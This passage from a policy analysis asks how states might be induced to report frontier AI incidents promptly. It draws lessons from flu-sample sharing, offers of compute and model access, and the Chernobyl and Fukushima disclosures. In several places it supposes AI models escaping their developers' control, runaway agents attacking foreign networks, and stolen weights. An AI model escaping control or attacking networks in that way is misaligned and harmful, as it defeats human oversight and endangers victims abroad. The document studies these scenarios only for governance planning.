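Defenders of linking samples to benefits have a reasonable reply about speed. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Pakistan, speaking for a group of countries at the November talks, said "availability somewhere" was not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Pakistan added that countries will share quickly when they can see what they will get in return. South Centre argues that contracts over sequences are feasible because existing databases already make users accept binding terms. It would stop users from avoiding those terms by applying the same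 conditions to everyone, with no open alternative.

Pakistan's argument is strongest in the first days of an outbreak, when perhaps only one country has the virus and every laboratory wants it, and it weakens as the virus spreads. South Centre's answer also requires almost every country to refuse to share samples outside the exchange, and the American deals suggest that many won't.

Love therefore seems right that permission to sell is the better way to get vaccine from companies. But his plan does less to get viruses from countries, since they would be entitled to the same vaccine even if they had shared nothing. Early sharing would rest on duty, scientific custom and trust. The agreement already has some of this weakness, because it allocates vaccine by risk and need. A penalty aimed at AI companies could similarly make them compensate foreign victims without giving their government any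 reason to warn those victims sooner.

### Who needs whom in an AI incident?

The influenza bargain depends on one party having the virus and another having the vaccine. The table compares that situation with an incident at an AI developer whose systems are all in its home country.

| | Influenza outbreak | AI incident in a frontier state |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the hazard? | The state with the outbreak, which has the virus | The frontier state, whose developer has the model and its records |
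| Who holds the remedy? | Vaccine makers, mostly abroad | Mostly the same developer and its government |
| Who needs whom? | Each side needs the other | Other states need the frontier state, which needs little from them |

Indonesia wanted vaccines badly enough to enter a dispute with the WHO over them. A frontier AI state would rarely want compute or technical assistance that badly, because its developers know the model, control the machines it runs on and employ many of the people best qualified to work out what went wrong.

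The contrast is less sharp when copies of the model are running abroad. Suppose an escaped model would do 60 units of harm at home, and the frontier state's own engineers can prevent 50 of them. Foreign help is then worth at most 10, less than the 33.5 that the frontier state in the earlier example needed to report. If most of the copies are on foreign servers and keep attacking networks at home, the engineers might prevent only 20 units. Help from the countries with the servers could then be worth 40, enough for the state to report without any further reward.

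Even then, the state may prefer to wait. If there is a 30% chance that the incident would come out anyway and foreign governments would then help, only 70% of the 40 units, or 28, counts in favour of reporting now. Partners would still need to add a reward of more than 5.5. This is much less than before, and the influenza case suggests that a smaller reward is enough when the state already needs something from the people it would be warning.

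Damage abroad has less effect on a state's incentive to report than damage at home. If an American model harms only a hospital in Brazil, Brazil's help would prevent no harm in the United States, so it gives the United States no further reason to report. Brazil would need OpenAI's or Anthropic's records more urgently than either company would need anything from Brazil. The chance of exposure does rise, because the hospital may notice the attack and trace it. The hospital would also have some evidence of its own.

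Theft separates the hazard from its developer in another way. Once a thief has copied a model's weights to a foreign country, the frontier state can no longer switch the model off, and a foreign government may be better placed to find the machines. The developer still knows the most about what the model can do and how to detect it, so in this case, unusually, each side has part of the remedy. But the frontier state still has a strong motive to hide the theft from its rivals. If the thief publishes the weights, most of that motive disappears, but by then a warning would be too late to stop the spread.

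Some outbreaks also begin in places with plenty of expertise. In 2026 researchers based in Switzerland were among the first to sequence a hantavirus behind an outbreak, and they published the sequence without restrictions on its use. Ugandan and Congolese researchers also published sequences from an Ebola outbreak, but attached conditions to their use. Scientists rather than governments made these choices, and two cases are weak evidence. Still, the Swiss group was closer to a frontier state's position than Indonesia was, and it shared its sequence without asking for anything in return. People who already have expertise may be more likely to share technical details out of professional custom than in exchange for an offer of expertise. Custom would do less to get the theft of a model reported, because the theft involves commercial and military secrets that a virus sequence usually doesn't.

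## What are compute, model access and expertise worth to a state that already leads?

Indonesia bargained over flu samples because it wanted vaccine that others made. The United States and China want much less from other countries' AI industries, and they want different things. Compute, for example, would be worth far more to China than to the United States, but the United States is best placed to supply it and has spent four years restricting China's access to it.

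### How much compute could anyone offer?

The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large clusters of AI chips. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG that draws partly on Epoch's data, puts the European Union's share below 5%.

Suppose the EU had a full 5% and gave it all away. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the gift would save each recipient this much time:

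| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute, 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Increase from the EU's entire stock | 7% | 33% |
| Time to grow by as much anyway | about 3 weeks | about 3 months |

Even a tenth of the EU's compute would be an extraordinary amount to give for a warning, yet American compute would grow by that much in two days. The gift would probably save China more than three months of growth, because its compute seems to be growing more slowly than the world's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

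These newer figures count chips rather than working clusters, so they can't be combined with the EU's share. The Chinese numbers are also uncertain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because it includes only systems that outsiders could verify. On every estimate, though, the United States still has several times as much compute as China.

Extra compute would do little to help a frontier state deal with an incident. OpenAI used around 7,000 chips to search its records for break-ins, while a state with three-quarters of Stanford HAI's world total would have the equivalent of about 13 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. In the reporting rule, compute therefore counts almost entirely toward R, the reward for reporting, and adds almost nothing to S, the domestic harm that outside help would avert.

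Governments also own little of the compute they might offer. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government would have to buy capacity from them, order them to provide it, or let China buy chips that it otherwise couldn't. The last option would cost the US government the least money but would give up the most strategic advantage.

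### Would China accept American chips?

Chinese companies want more chips than they can legally get. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites a separate estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Domestic production won't close the gap soon, since Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

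The Chinese government is more hesitant. The United States has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat better than the H100, but a US official told Congress in July that very few had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

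By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes this to the government's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so importing the stockpile would have increased China's compute by roughly 30%, almost as much as adding the EU's entire compute stock would.

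China has therefore turned down, at least for now, about as much compute as any group of states without frontier AI could offer. It might respond differently to newer chips or a promise of steady supply. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply chain shocks as the United States, so a reliable source could be worth more than a single delivery. But the United States eased its chip controls before the May summit and tightened them again in November, and China would be unwise to depend on a promise that could be reversed as quickly.

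An offer that appeals to Chinese companies may not persuade the Chinese government, which decides whether to warn other countries. ByteDance might value 100,000 chips enormously, but that gives officials little reason to disclose an embarrassing incident if they would rather ByteDance bought from Huawei. It is also unclear which company should get the chips, since giving them to the developer that had the incident rewards the company that failed, while giving them to its competitors leaves the developer with even less reason to tell Beijing what happened.

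### What would the United States give up?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. These controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of their Chinese rivals, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Rewarding China with chips for reporting incidents would weaken these controls. Washington would get a warning only if an incident happened and China reported it honestly, whereas China would train models on the chips for years.

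The existing licence rules allow some chip sales to China. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that an exporter of H200s has to show that its sales to China won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Chips that meet this condition could be offered as a reward for reporting incidents. This would take little away from American companies, but the reward would be limited to chips that Beijing doesn't seem to want very much.

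Renting might suit Washington better, because an American company could cut off a Chinese customer's access at any time. In April 2026, US controls still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, according to Epoch AI. The November restrictions covered some of that business, so Washington could now offer to lift them again in return for reports. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes new guidance meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through their overseas subsidiaries. It leaves existing data centres in operation, so some Chinese companies have less need of a new offer.

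Washington likes that it can cut off rented compute, but this makes the offer less valuable to Beijing, which fears depending on American technology.

China has nothing comparable to offer the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States may value other countries' data-centre sites and chipmaking machines more than their existing compute.

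### Access to a rival's models

How much a frontier state could learn from a rival's model depends on the kind of access:

- Through an app or a programming interface, it could see what the model does with its safeguards on.
- With some safeguards removed, as for a safety tester, it could find out the worst the model might do, such as which computer systems it could break into.
- With a copy of the weights, it could run the model itself and alter it, and the rival could never take the copy back.

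China has the most to gain. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists it among the few countries where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered neither their chatbots nor API access in January 2025. AsiaOne reports that Beijing is worried about the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and that Chinese companies want to develop their own versions. With tester access to Mythos, Chinese engineers could look for weaknesses in their country's power grids and banks before an attacker did. They could also look for weaknesses in other countries' systems, so Washington would hesitate to allow it.

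Americans also worry that Chinese companies will copy their models, as the September accusation against six of them showed. Official access would make it easier for a company to train on an American model's answers. Limiting the number of questions a Chinese tester could ask would help only a little, because thorough safety testing also requires many questions. If the accusation is true, some Chinese companies can already use American models unofficially and would gain less from official access.

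The United States would gain less from most Chinese models. Its own are more capable, and it can download many Chinese ones because their developers publish the weights. It would learn more from models that nobody outside China has seen. An early look at one could show how far behind China is, or help American defenders recognise an attack by that model. Beijing knows this too. In July, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Chinese authorities discussed with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

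In October Beijing proposed formal controls that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of banned or restricted exports. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the draft would ban companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or agents built for national defence and critical infrastructure. It would also let the government restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. At least two existing Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, are over that size. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of some design technology for stacked AI chips.

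The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it would exempt technology that developers have already published. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that, according to the commerce ministry, the changes are routine, target no particular country and should prevent the loss of control over technology. Public consultation ran until 15 November, and exporters had to start registering certain transfers while the rules were still a draft.

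If the final rules are similar, Beijing could offer the United States supervised online access to a powerful model fairly easily, but handing over its weights might need an exception. The rules could also slow incident reports. A detailed account of how a restricted model escaped its developer's control might reveal technology that the developer is barred from exporting, so a cautious developer would ask permission before sending the report.

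The United States has been restrictive too. PBS News reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, asked Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that the restrictions were later lifted. Controls like these give a state something to bargain with, because it can offer access as a favour only if it would otherwise withhold it. But a government that had lost access in June would see getting it back as the end of a punishment, and it might ask what Washington would demand next time.

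### What do outside experts know?

In the first hours of an incident, outsiders could add little to what the developer's own staff know. A visiting expert would need permission to see the system and time to understand it, and the developer's engineers would have to stop working on the emergency to explain it.

Outsiders become more useful when someone has to work out what the model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and looks for ways around their safeguards. Dennis and colleagues note that in 2024 it was setting up channels to share test results with other countries. People who had tested a model before it escaped or was stolen could quickly say which attacks to expect from it. They might also notice a failure that its developer had missed or did not want to find.

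Much of that knowledge would help the potential victims more than the frontier state. If thieves steal the weights of an American model, British testers could tell a hospital in Manchester what the model can do to its network, but OpenAI or Anthropic would already know most of this. American developers have also let the British institute test their models voluntarily, without any reward to Washington, so offering British testing in return for a warning would mostly promise the United States something it already has.

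Chinese developers have less contact with Western testers, so the same offer would add more to what they have. It would also be riskier for them, since foreigners who tested a Chinese model properly would learn its weaknesses. The US and Chinese governments already plan to compare testing methods in their regular dialogue, which gives China a safer way to learn some of the same things.

Specialists in other fields might be worth more to both countries. A laboratory that finds its model has helped someone design a pathogen needs biologists, and the United States and China already have plenty. But if its agent is inside a foreign power grid, it needs the engineers who run that grid, and only the other country has them. So the outside expertise most likely to matter in an emergency is knowledge of other countries' systems, and a frontier state can get it only by telling those countries what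 has happened.

### Proposals for benefit sharing

Benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that states could share: the resources for building AI, such as compute and data; access to finished systems; and money from companies' profits or taxes. Some supporters want to speed up growth in poorer countries or help them develop their own technology. Others see sharing as a way to win cooperation from foreign governments.

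Under most of these plans, frontier states provide help to other countries. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI training and access in developing countries, and China's 2023 governance initiative makes "shared benefits" one of its three basic principles. A reward for reporting incidents would have to go to the frontier state instead.

| Proposal | Whom it is meant to win over | Could it bind a frontier state? |
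|---|---|---|
| AI access in return for following safety standards | States that might ignore the standards | Hardly, because it supplies the access |
| A share of the AI windfall | States tempted to join a race | Only one that expects to lose the race |
| A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | States willing to forgo dangerous models | Only if it accepts inspection itself |
| Reassurance for a rival | A competing frontier state | Yes, if the benefit is conditional and the rival trusts it |

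The windfall argument is that AI could make its leading developers and their host countries enormously rich, and a small part of that wealth might persuade others not to race. Suppose a lagging country has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing would cost it 5. Racing is then worth 5 on average, so the country does better to stay out if the leader credibly promises it 8 for doing so.

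This reasoning gives the leader no new reason to report incidents, since the leader would be the one sharing the benefits. It could influence China, a frontier state that is behind the United States. But the benefits would arrive years after any incident China might report today, and the United States might decide not to share them once it had won the race. Beijing would have to trust a government that currently limits which chips China may buy, which seems a lot to expect.

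The proposal for an IAEA-style body draws on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" programme, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology and led to the creation of the IAEA. Dennis and colleagues describe an AI version in which an American-led alliance would share AI's benefits with countries that commit to developing AI safely and not passing high-risk models to non-members.

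The nuclear bargain is a less encouraging model for frontier states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, keep their weapons and accept inspections of their civilian plants voluntarily. An AI agency built the same way would learn little about frontier companies in places like California, though it would learn a lot about countries like Brazil. It could help with incident reporting only if frontier states opened their own companies' records to it, and they already have most of the benefits it would distribute.

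The GovAI report only briefly describes the closest proposal to a reward for a frontier state. If the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competing states restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. Washington could make prompt warning of incidents one of the conditions. Dennis and colleagues expect such a programme to face greater political and security obstacles than sharing benefits with friendly countries. It would also work in only one direction, because China couldn't offer the same reassurance to a United States that was far ahead.

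### Would a reward spread dangerous capability?

One objection to all three inducements is that they could make AI more dangerous. Compute can train a better hacking agent, and a tester's access can reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards. A compute reward would also, perversely, go to a state that has just shown that one of its developers couldn't keep control of a model or protect it from theft.

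Supporters can reply that the supplier may choose safer forms of sharing. It could offer an older model, or one that only finds and fixes security flaws, and keep the weights on its own machines. It could rent out compute for running existing models rather than training new ones. Dennis and colleagues point out that sharing defensive tools can also protect the supplier, since a cyberattack stopped in one country may not reach another.

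These precautions work better for other states than for frontier states. A country without advanced AI may value last year's American model highly. China has advanced models of its own, so last year's American model would be worth little to it, and an old Chinese model would be worth even less to the United States. A country that already has a lot of compute can also easily get around restrictions on use. If China received chips that it could use only for safety research, it could move its existing safety work onto them and train new models on the chips this freed up.

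The risk that sharing will speed up the race is harder to judge. Sharing can reduce competition if the country behind no longer fears being shut out. But Dennis and colleagues cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggesting that some transfers would increase it, because a state that has nearly caught up has more reason to compete. A third more compute might have that effect on China, but a patch for a vulnerable power grid almost certainly would not. The safest rewards are therefore mostly those that would add least to a frontier state's existing capabilities.

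### Can partners withhold the reward?

A benefit gives a state a reason to report incidents only if the state would get less by staying silent. A state would get many of the benefits above whether or not it reported. The United States, for example, eased its export controls on Nvidia's H200 chips for reasons unrelated to incident reporting. If the United States later suspected that Beijing was hiding an incident, stopping the sales would hurt Nvidia and endanger the trade truce, and the suspicion might be wrong.

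The reporting rule shows how much this matters. Let B be the value of a benefit that a state already receives, and suppose its partners would stop it only if they caught the state hiding an incident. A state that reports keeps all of B, while one that stays silent loses it with probability q. Only qB therefore counts in favour of reporting:

qB + S + qP > (1 − q)C.

In the earlier example, C is 50, q is 0.3 and P is 5 for the frontier state. If outside help is worth nothing to that state, a reward paid only for a report has to exceed 33.5, while a benefit it already receives has to be worth more than about 112, over three times as much. If its partners would never stop the benefit, no amount is enough.

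Sharing data about satellites has the same weakness. The United States gives space-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions, and Dennis and colleagues cite this as proof that countries with little trust in each other can share sensitive information. But debris from a Chinese satellite could hit an American one, so Washington would harm itself by withholding the data. Defensive AI tools are similar. If someone is using a stolen model to attack banks everywhere, the United States may want Chinese banks to have the fix whether or not Beijing has been candid.

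Governments could reserve a separate benefit for states that report. The United States, for example, might set aside a quota of chip licences and release it only after a verified Chinese warning, while ordinary trade continued unchanged. If the two governments agreed the terms in advance and let an outside body decide whether a report qualifies, it would be harder for either to change its mind later. The quota would have to be large enough to outweigh what China would lose by disclosing an incident, and China would have to allow the chips to be imported.

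## Did the Soviet Union and Japan accept foreign help after nuclear accidents?

Both countries accepted foreign help, but neither seems to have disclosed its accident in order to get it. They are a useful comparison for frontier AI states because each had a large nuclear industry and many specialists, whereas most countries that wanted meningitis vaccine depended on outsiders. The Soviet government said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl explosion until radiation had reached Sweden. Japan reported trouble at its nuclear plants within hours of the 2011 tsunami, when it could hardly have hidden the problem.

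### From the explosion to the announcement

One of the four reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986.

| Time since the explosion | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The fire is out, according to a false report to the Soviet leadership |
| 1½ days | Buses evacuate Pripyat, the town next to the plant |
| 58 hours | A Swedish nuclear plant detects radiation |
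| 68 hours | Soviet television announces an accident |
| 81 hours | A Soviet official asks West Germans for advice on graphite fires |
| 5 days | Moscow declines American help |

The alarm in Sweden came at 9 a.m. on Monday 28 April at the Forsmark plant north of Stockholm, according to *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986). At first nobody there knew where the radiation came from. A broadcast from the time, quoted by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, said that about 600 workers left Forsmark because the Swedes suspected a leak of their own, and that Finland and Norway had also found raised levels. That afternoon Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials whether there had been an accident and got no confirmation. Moscow announced one at 9 p.m.

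Ignorance explains part of the delay. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that the energy ministry told the Politburo, the country's top leadership, that firefighters had put out the fire by 3.30 a.m. and that nobody needed to leave Pripyat. But the leadership soon learned that the accident was much worse and decided to evacuate the town. By Sunday at the latest, it knew enough to warn neighbouring countries, and it still waited more than a day.

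Sweden's detection of the radiation very probably forced the announcement. Marples (1986), in a book written that summer, describes the authorities slowly releasing information after two days of silence, by which time the cloud had drifted over Scandinavia. The full Politburo also first discussed the accident on 28 April, so some statement might have been coming anyway, but the answer Swedish diplomats got that afternoon suggests it wasn't coming soon.

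The delay does not fit well with the reporting rule, under which a high chance of exposure, q, should be enough to make a state report without any reward. A burning reactor was almost certain to send radiation across a border, so q was close to 1 from the first day. Soviet leaders may not have realised this. They may also have been choosing to wait another day and see, an option the rule leaves out. An official who hopes the problem is smaller than it looks can keep putting off a decision without ever deciding to conceal anything. OpenAI described much the same behaviour when it explained its delay over the Medicare break-in.

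Silence also made outsiders assume the worst, even when Moscow told the truth. On 29 April the Soviet government said that two people had died, which was correct for the first day. UPI (1986), an American news agency, reported this alongside an unconfirmed report of more than 2,000 deaths, which nobody ever substantiated. According to an American government memo in the National Security Archive's collection, the entire intelligence community considered the Soviet figure "preposterous". Moscow would have had a better chance of being believed if it had warned Sweden two days earlier.

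### What Moscow asked for

Time reported that a scientific officer from the Soviet embassy in Bonn arrived without an appointment on Tuesday morning at the Atomforum, West Germany's nuclear industry association, and asked whether the Germans knew anyone who could advise on putting out a graphite fire. Time also reported a similar request to Sweden's nuclear authority the same day, and UPI's *Soviets ask Swedish help in extinguishing reactor fire* (1986) reported the Swedish request too.

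These requests are the best evidence in the case about inducements. The Soviet Union wanted advice badly enough to send a man to ask for it in person about 13 hours after announcing the accident. It had needed the advice just as much on Sunday, when its helicopters began dropping sand, lead and boron on the reactor, but it did not break its silence to get it. Help that the government wanted was not enough to make it disclose the accident even a day earlier.

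The reason may be that asking for help reveals what a government is hiding. The Otago Daily Times reported an Atomforum spokesman as saying that the visitor's information indicated a meltdown and an uncontrolled fire, much more than Moscow had publicly admitted. In Time's view, Soviet officials were reluctant to seek much help while they were still pretending that little had happened. Once the accident was public, they had less to lose by asking, so disclosure led to assistance, not the other way round.

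Moscow was also selective about whom it asked for help. President Ronald Reagan sent a message offering help, and the White House called on the Soviet Union to meet its international obligations by informing the world, according to reports in the archives of BTA, the Bulgarian news agency. On Wednesday afternoon, a Soviet diplomat delivered a note that thanked Reagan and said help was not needed for the moment, according to State Department press guidance now in the Reagan Library. The Soviet Union had provided no technical information beyond its public announcements, according to the same guidance.

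The Soviet government asked neutral Sweden and a private association in West Germany for help, but refused help from its main rival, the United States. It did accept help from an individual American, Dr Robert Gale, a bone-marrow specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Gale flew to Moscow in early May with the backing of Armand Hammer, a businessman with old Soviet connections. He brought experience, drugs and equipment that Soviet hospitals were short of, but the bone-marrow transplants did little good. Two of the 13 patients who received them were still alive three years later.

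Pieces of highly radioactive graphite covered the roofs of the Chernobyl plant, and Soviet remote-controlled machines failed there almost immediately. The Soviet Union obtained robots from West Germany, but one broke down on the roof, and soldiers with shovels cleared much of the debris. The Soviet Union needed help with this work, but no country had a machine that could do it reliably. The robots arrived months after the Soviet Union disclosed the accident, so they can't have influenced the disclosure.

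The offers of help may have had more effect on what Moscow disclosed later. In early May the leaders of seven industrialised countries issued a statement offering aid and asking for information on the cause. The head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, visited the same week at Soviet invitation and flew over the plant. The government also agreed to send the agency daily radiation readings from seven stations. The visit gave the government little help in fighting the fire, but it provided a credible witness when few people believed official statements, which may have been more useful.

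### The account in Vienna

In late August, four months after the explosion, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov went to the IAEA in Vienna. Legasov spoke for about five hours, and the delegation handed over a report of almost 400 pages. It took questions from foreign specialists and admitted that it did not yet know where all the reactor's fuel was. It also proposed that the IAEA work on protective clothing, firefighting robots, and methods for fighting nuclear and graphite fires, most of which the Soviet Union had lacked in April.

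The promise of such work may have encouraged some of the candour, but other motives look stronger. At a Politburo session that summer, according to notes summarised by the National Security Archive, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, insisted on informing both the West and the socialist countries, some of which ran Soviet-supplied reactors. The Soviet Union also had a reputation to repair. An American assessment in the Reagan Library predicted that Soviet reactors would lose their export market for a while, and that the failure to give early warning could alienate European governments and publics for a long time. Foreign laboratories had also been measuring the fallout for months, so a false account of the release would have been easy to expose.

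The Soviet account was less reliable where outsiders had no measurements. In 1992, after more information had come out, the IAEA's safety advisers concluded that it had blamed the operators and understated the faults in the reactor's design. A frontier AI state could likewise describe accurately what victims had already seen of a runaway agent, but disclose much less about how its company had trained the model.

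### Japan reports quickly

Japan behaved very differently, though it also had far less opportunity to keep quiet. An earthquake of magnitude 9 struck off its coast at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011, and the tsunami that followed knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A report by the IAEA (2011) gives the first exchanges almost to the minute:

- At 06:42 the agency activated its emergency system after a warning from its own seismic safety centre.
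- At 07:21 it reached Japan's official contact point.
- At 07:48 it offered help.
- At 08:06 it published the first message to other governments.

The offer came 18 minutes before the first message but is very unlikely to have prompted it, since Japan's regulator was already talking to the agency. People around the world were also watching the tsunami on television, so Fukushima is weak evidence of whether Japan would have reported an accident that nobody else could see.

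After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA passed on or recorded offers of help from 22 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and from the European Commission. Japan never formally invoked the international convention on assistance. It took help directly from governments and companies, but was slow to accept it. On the first day, US secretary of state Hillary Clinton said that American aircraft had delivered coolant, but officials then had to explain that Japan had managed without it. A few days later, chief cabinet secretary Yukio Edano turned down an American request to place nuclear experts in the prime minister's office.

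The help that Japan did accept was substantial:

| Help | When it came | Did Japan need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, freshwater barges and radiation surveys from the air, from the US military and energy department | From mid-March | Yes, mostly for speed and capacity after the tsunami |
| Engineers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Two set out on 12 March and a larger team followed | Partly, as a second opinion |
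| Robots from iRobot, an American company | Sent in March, first used inside the reactor buildings on 17 April | Yes, because Japan had none ready for the task |
| Water treatment from Areva of France and Kurion of the United States | In operation from June | Yes at first, until Toshiba added a system in August |

All the foreign help to Japan came after its first report, and none of it seems to have influenced that report. But several items filled gaps that Japan could not have filled as quickly alone, which suggests that even a technically advanced state can need outside help.

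The robots are the most surprising because Japan was a world leader in industrial robotics. It had developed robots for nuclear emergencies after a fatal accident at Tokaimura in 1999, but then let the programme lapse. The IAEA's 2015 report on Fukushima gives a broader explanation. Regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had assumed that Japan's plants were safe. Operators had not trained for such a severe accident, and in some cases complex emergency drills were not held because officials feared the public would conclude that the plants were dangerous.

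Japan would therefore have seen almost no value in an offer of assistance in 2010, a year before such help would have been very useful. Frontier AI states could make the same mistake. A government that believes its laboratories can contain any model will give little in return for a promise of containment experts, even if it might badly want them during an incident. Partners may therefore have to keep such offers open and repeat them when an incident occurs, as the IAEA did on 11 and 12 March 2011.

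### The quarrel over data

Japan sent its first report quickly but was slower to provide useful details. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo on 17 March, partly to get first-hand information and to press for timely official data. Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised to improve how the data was collected and delivered. The agency also posted liaison officers in Tokyo to improve communication with the regulator.

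Much of the problem was that the Japanese government didn't know what was happening. The loss of power had disabled the instruments, so even the operators had little idea of the state of the reactors. The government also relied on TEPCO for information, and the company acknowledged in 2016 that its president had told staff during the crisis not to use the word "meltdown". A foreign reward to the government would not have repaired the instruments and might not have changed what TEPCO told officials.

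On 16 March, the United States told its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had ordered people to leave only within 20 kilometres. American regulators lacked data and wrongly believed that a pool of spent fuel at one reactor had lost its water. The larger American distance made the Japanese order look reckless and embarrassed the government in front of its own public. Japanese and American officials began meeting daily on 22 March, which reduced the friction.

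One piece of evidence suggests that the prospect of help affected what Japan disclosed. On 14 March the science ministry gave the US military its computer forecasts of where the radiation would spread, nine days before the government published them. An official later said the ministry did this to obtain American support. If so, the prospect of help gained the United States detailed information, though not the original warning. The influenza exchange fits this pattern, since it trades samples rather than warnings.

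Foreign help is also effective only if the recipient uses it. American aircraft mapped the contamination from 17 March, and the Americans passed the results to Tokyo, where officials neither published them promptly nor used them to guide the evacuation.

Countries with less to offer received less information from Japan. South Korea had offered help in March like the others, but Japan did not warn it before TEPCO began releasing slightly radioactive water into the sea on 4 April, and South Korea protested.

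### The two conventions of 1986

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, no general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn Sweden. Five months later, on 26 September, governments adopted two conventions to fill the gap, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) and the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986). The United States and China are parties to both.

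| | Early notification | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material, actual or likely, that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state | A state's request for help, wherever the accident began |
| Main duty | Notify affected states and the IAEA "forthwith", then send details of the cause, the release and the weather | States that receive a request must promptly say whether they can help |
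| Who pays? | Not covered | The state that asked, unless the helper offers its services free or waives the bill |
| Confidentiality | Recipients may use details freely unless the sender gave them in confidence | Both sides protect confidential information and may use it only for the assistance |
| Legal protection | Not covered | Helpers have immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work |

The state that asked for help deals with other people's claims against its helpers, and compensates the helpers for injuries and lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct. But a state can opt out of these rules when it joins. The state that asked for help also keeps overall control of the operation on its own territory, which should reassure a government that worries about foreign experts taking charge.

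The assistance convention barely ties help to prompt notice. A state requesting help has to specify what it needs and, where practicable, give helpers the information they require to judge whether they can provide it. Nothing in the text reduces the help available to a state that hid its accident for a week. Such a rule would be hard to defend, since it would punish the people living near the reactor, and their neighbours, for their government's silence. Without one, though, the prospect of help gives a government little reason to report early, because it can stay quiet at first and still ask for help later.

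The notification convention also offers no reward for reporting. Its one provision on assistance, Article 8, helps potential victims. A country without nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system if it borders a state that has an active nuclear programme and hasn't joined the convention. In effect, the provision helps countries detect accidents that their neighbours haven't promised to report.

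The state where an accident happens makes the first judgment about whether it has a duty to notify, which depends on whether a release could matter abroad. If it decides the release could not, Article 3 allows but does not require a warning. Japan supplied information under this article in 2011. The duty covers accidents involving reactors, fuel plants, waste and radioactive sources, but nuclear weapons are not listed. The five recognised nuclear powers said separately that they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons. Frontier states would probably want a similar exemption for military AI.

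### How often have states used them?

Both conventions have wide membership. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) counted 134 parties to the notification convention and 129 to the assistance convention at the end of 2024. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties to the notification convention, including four international organisations.

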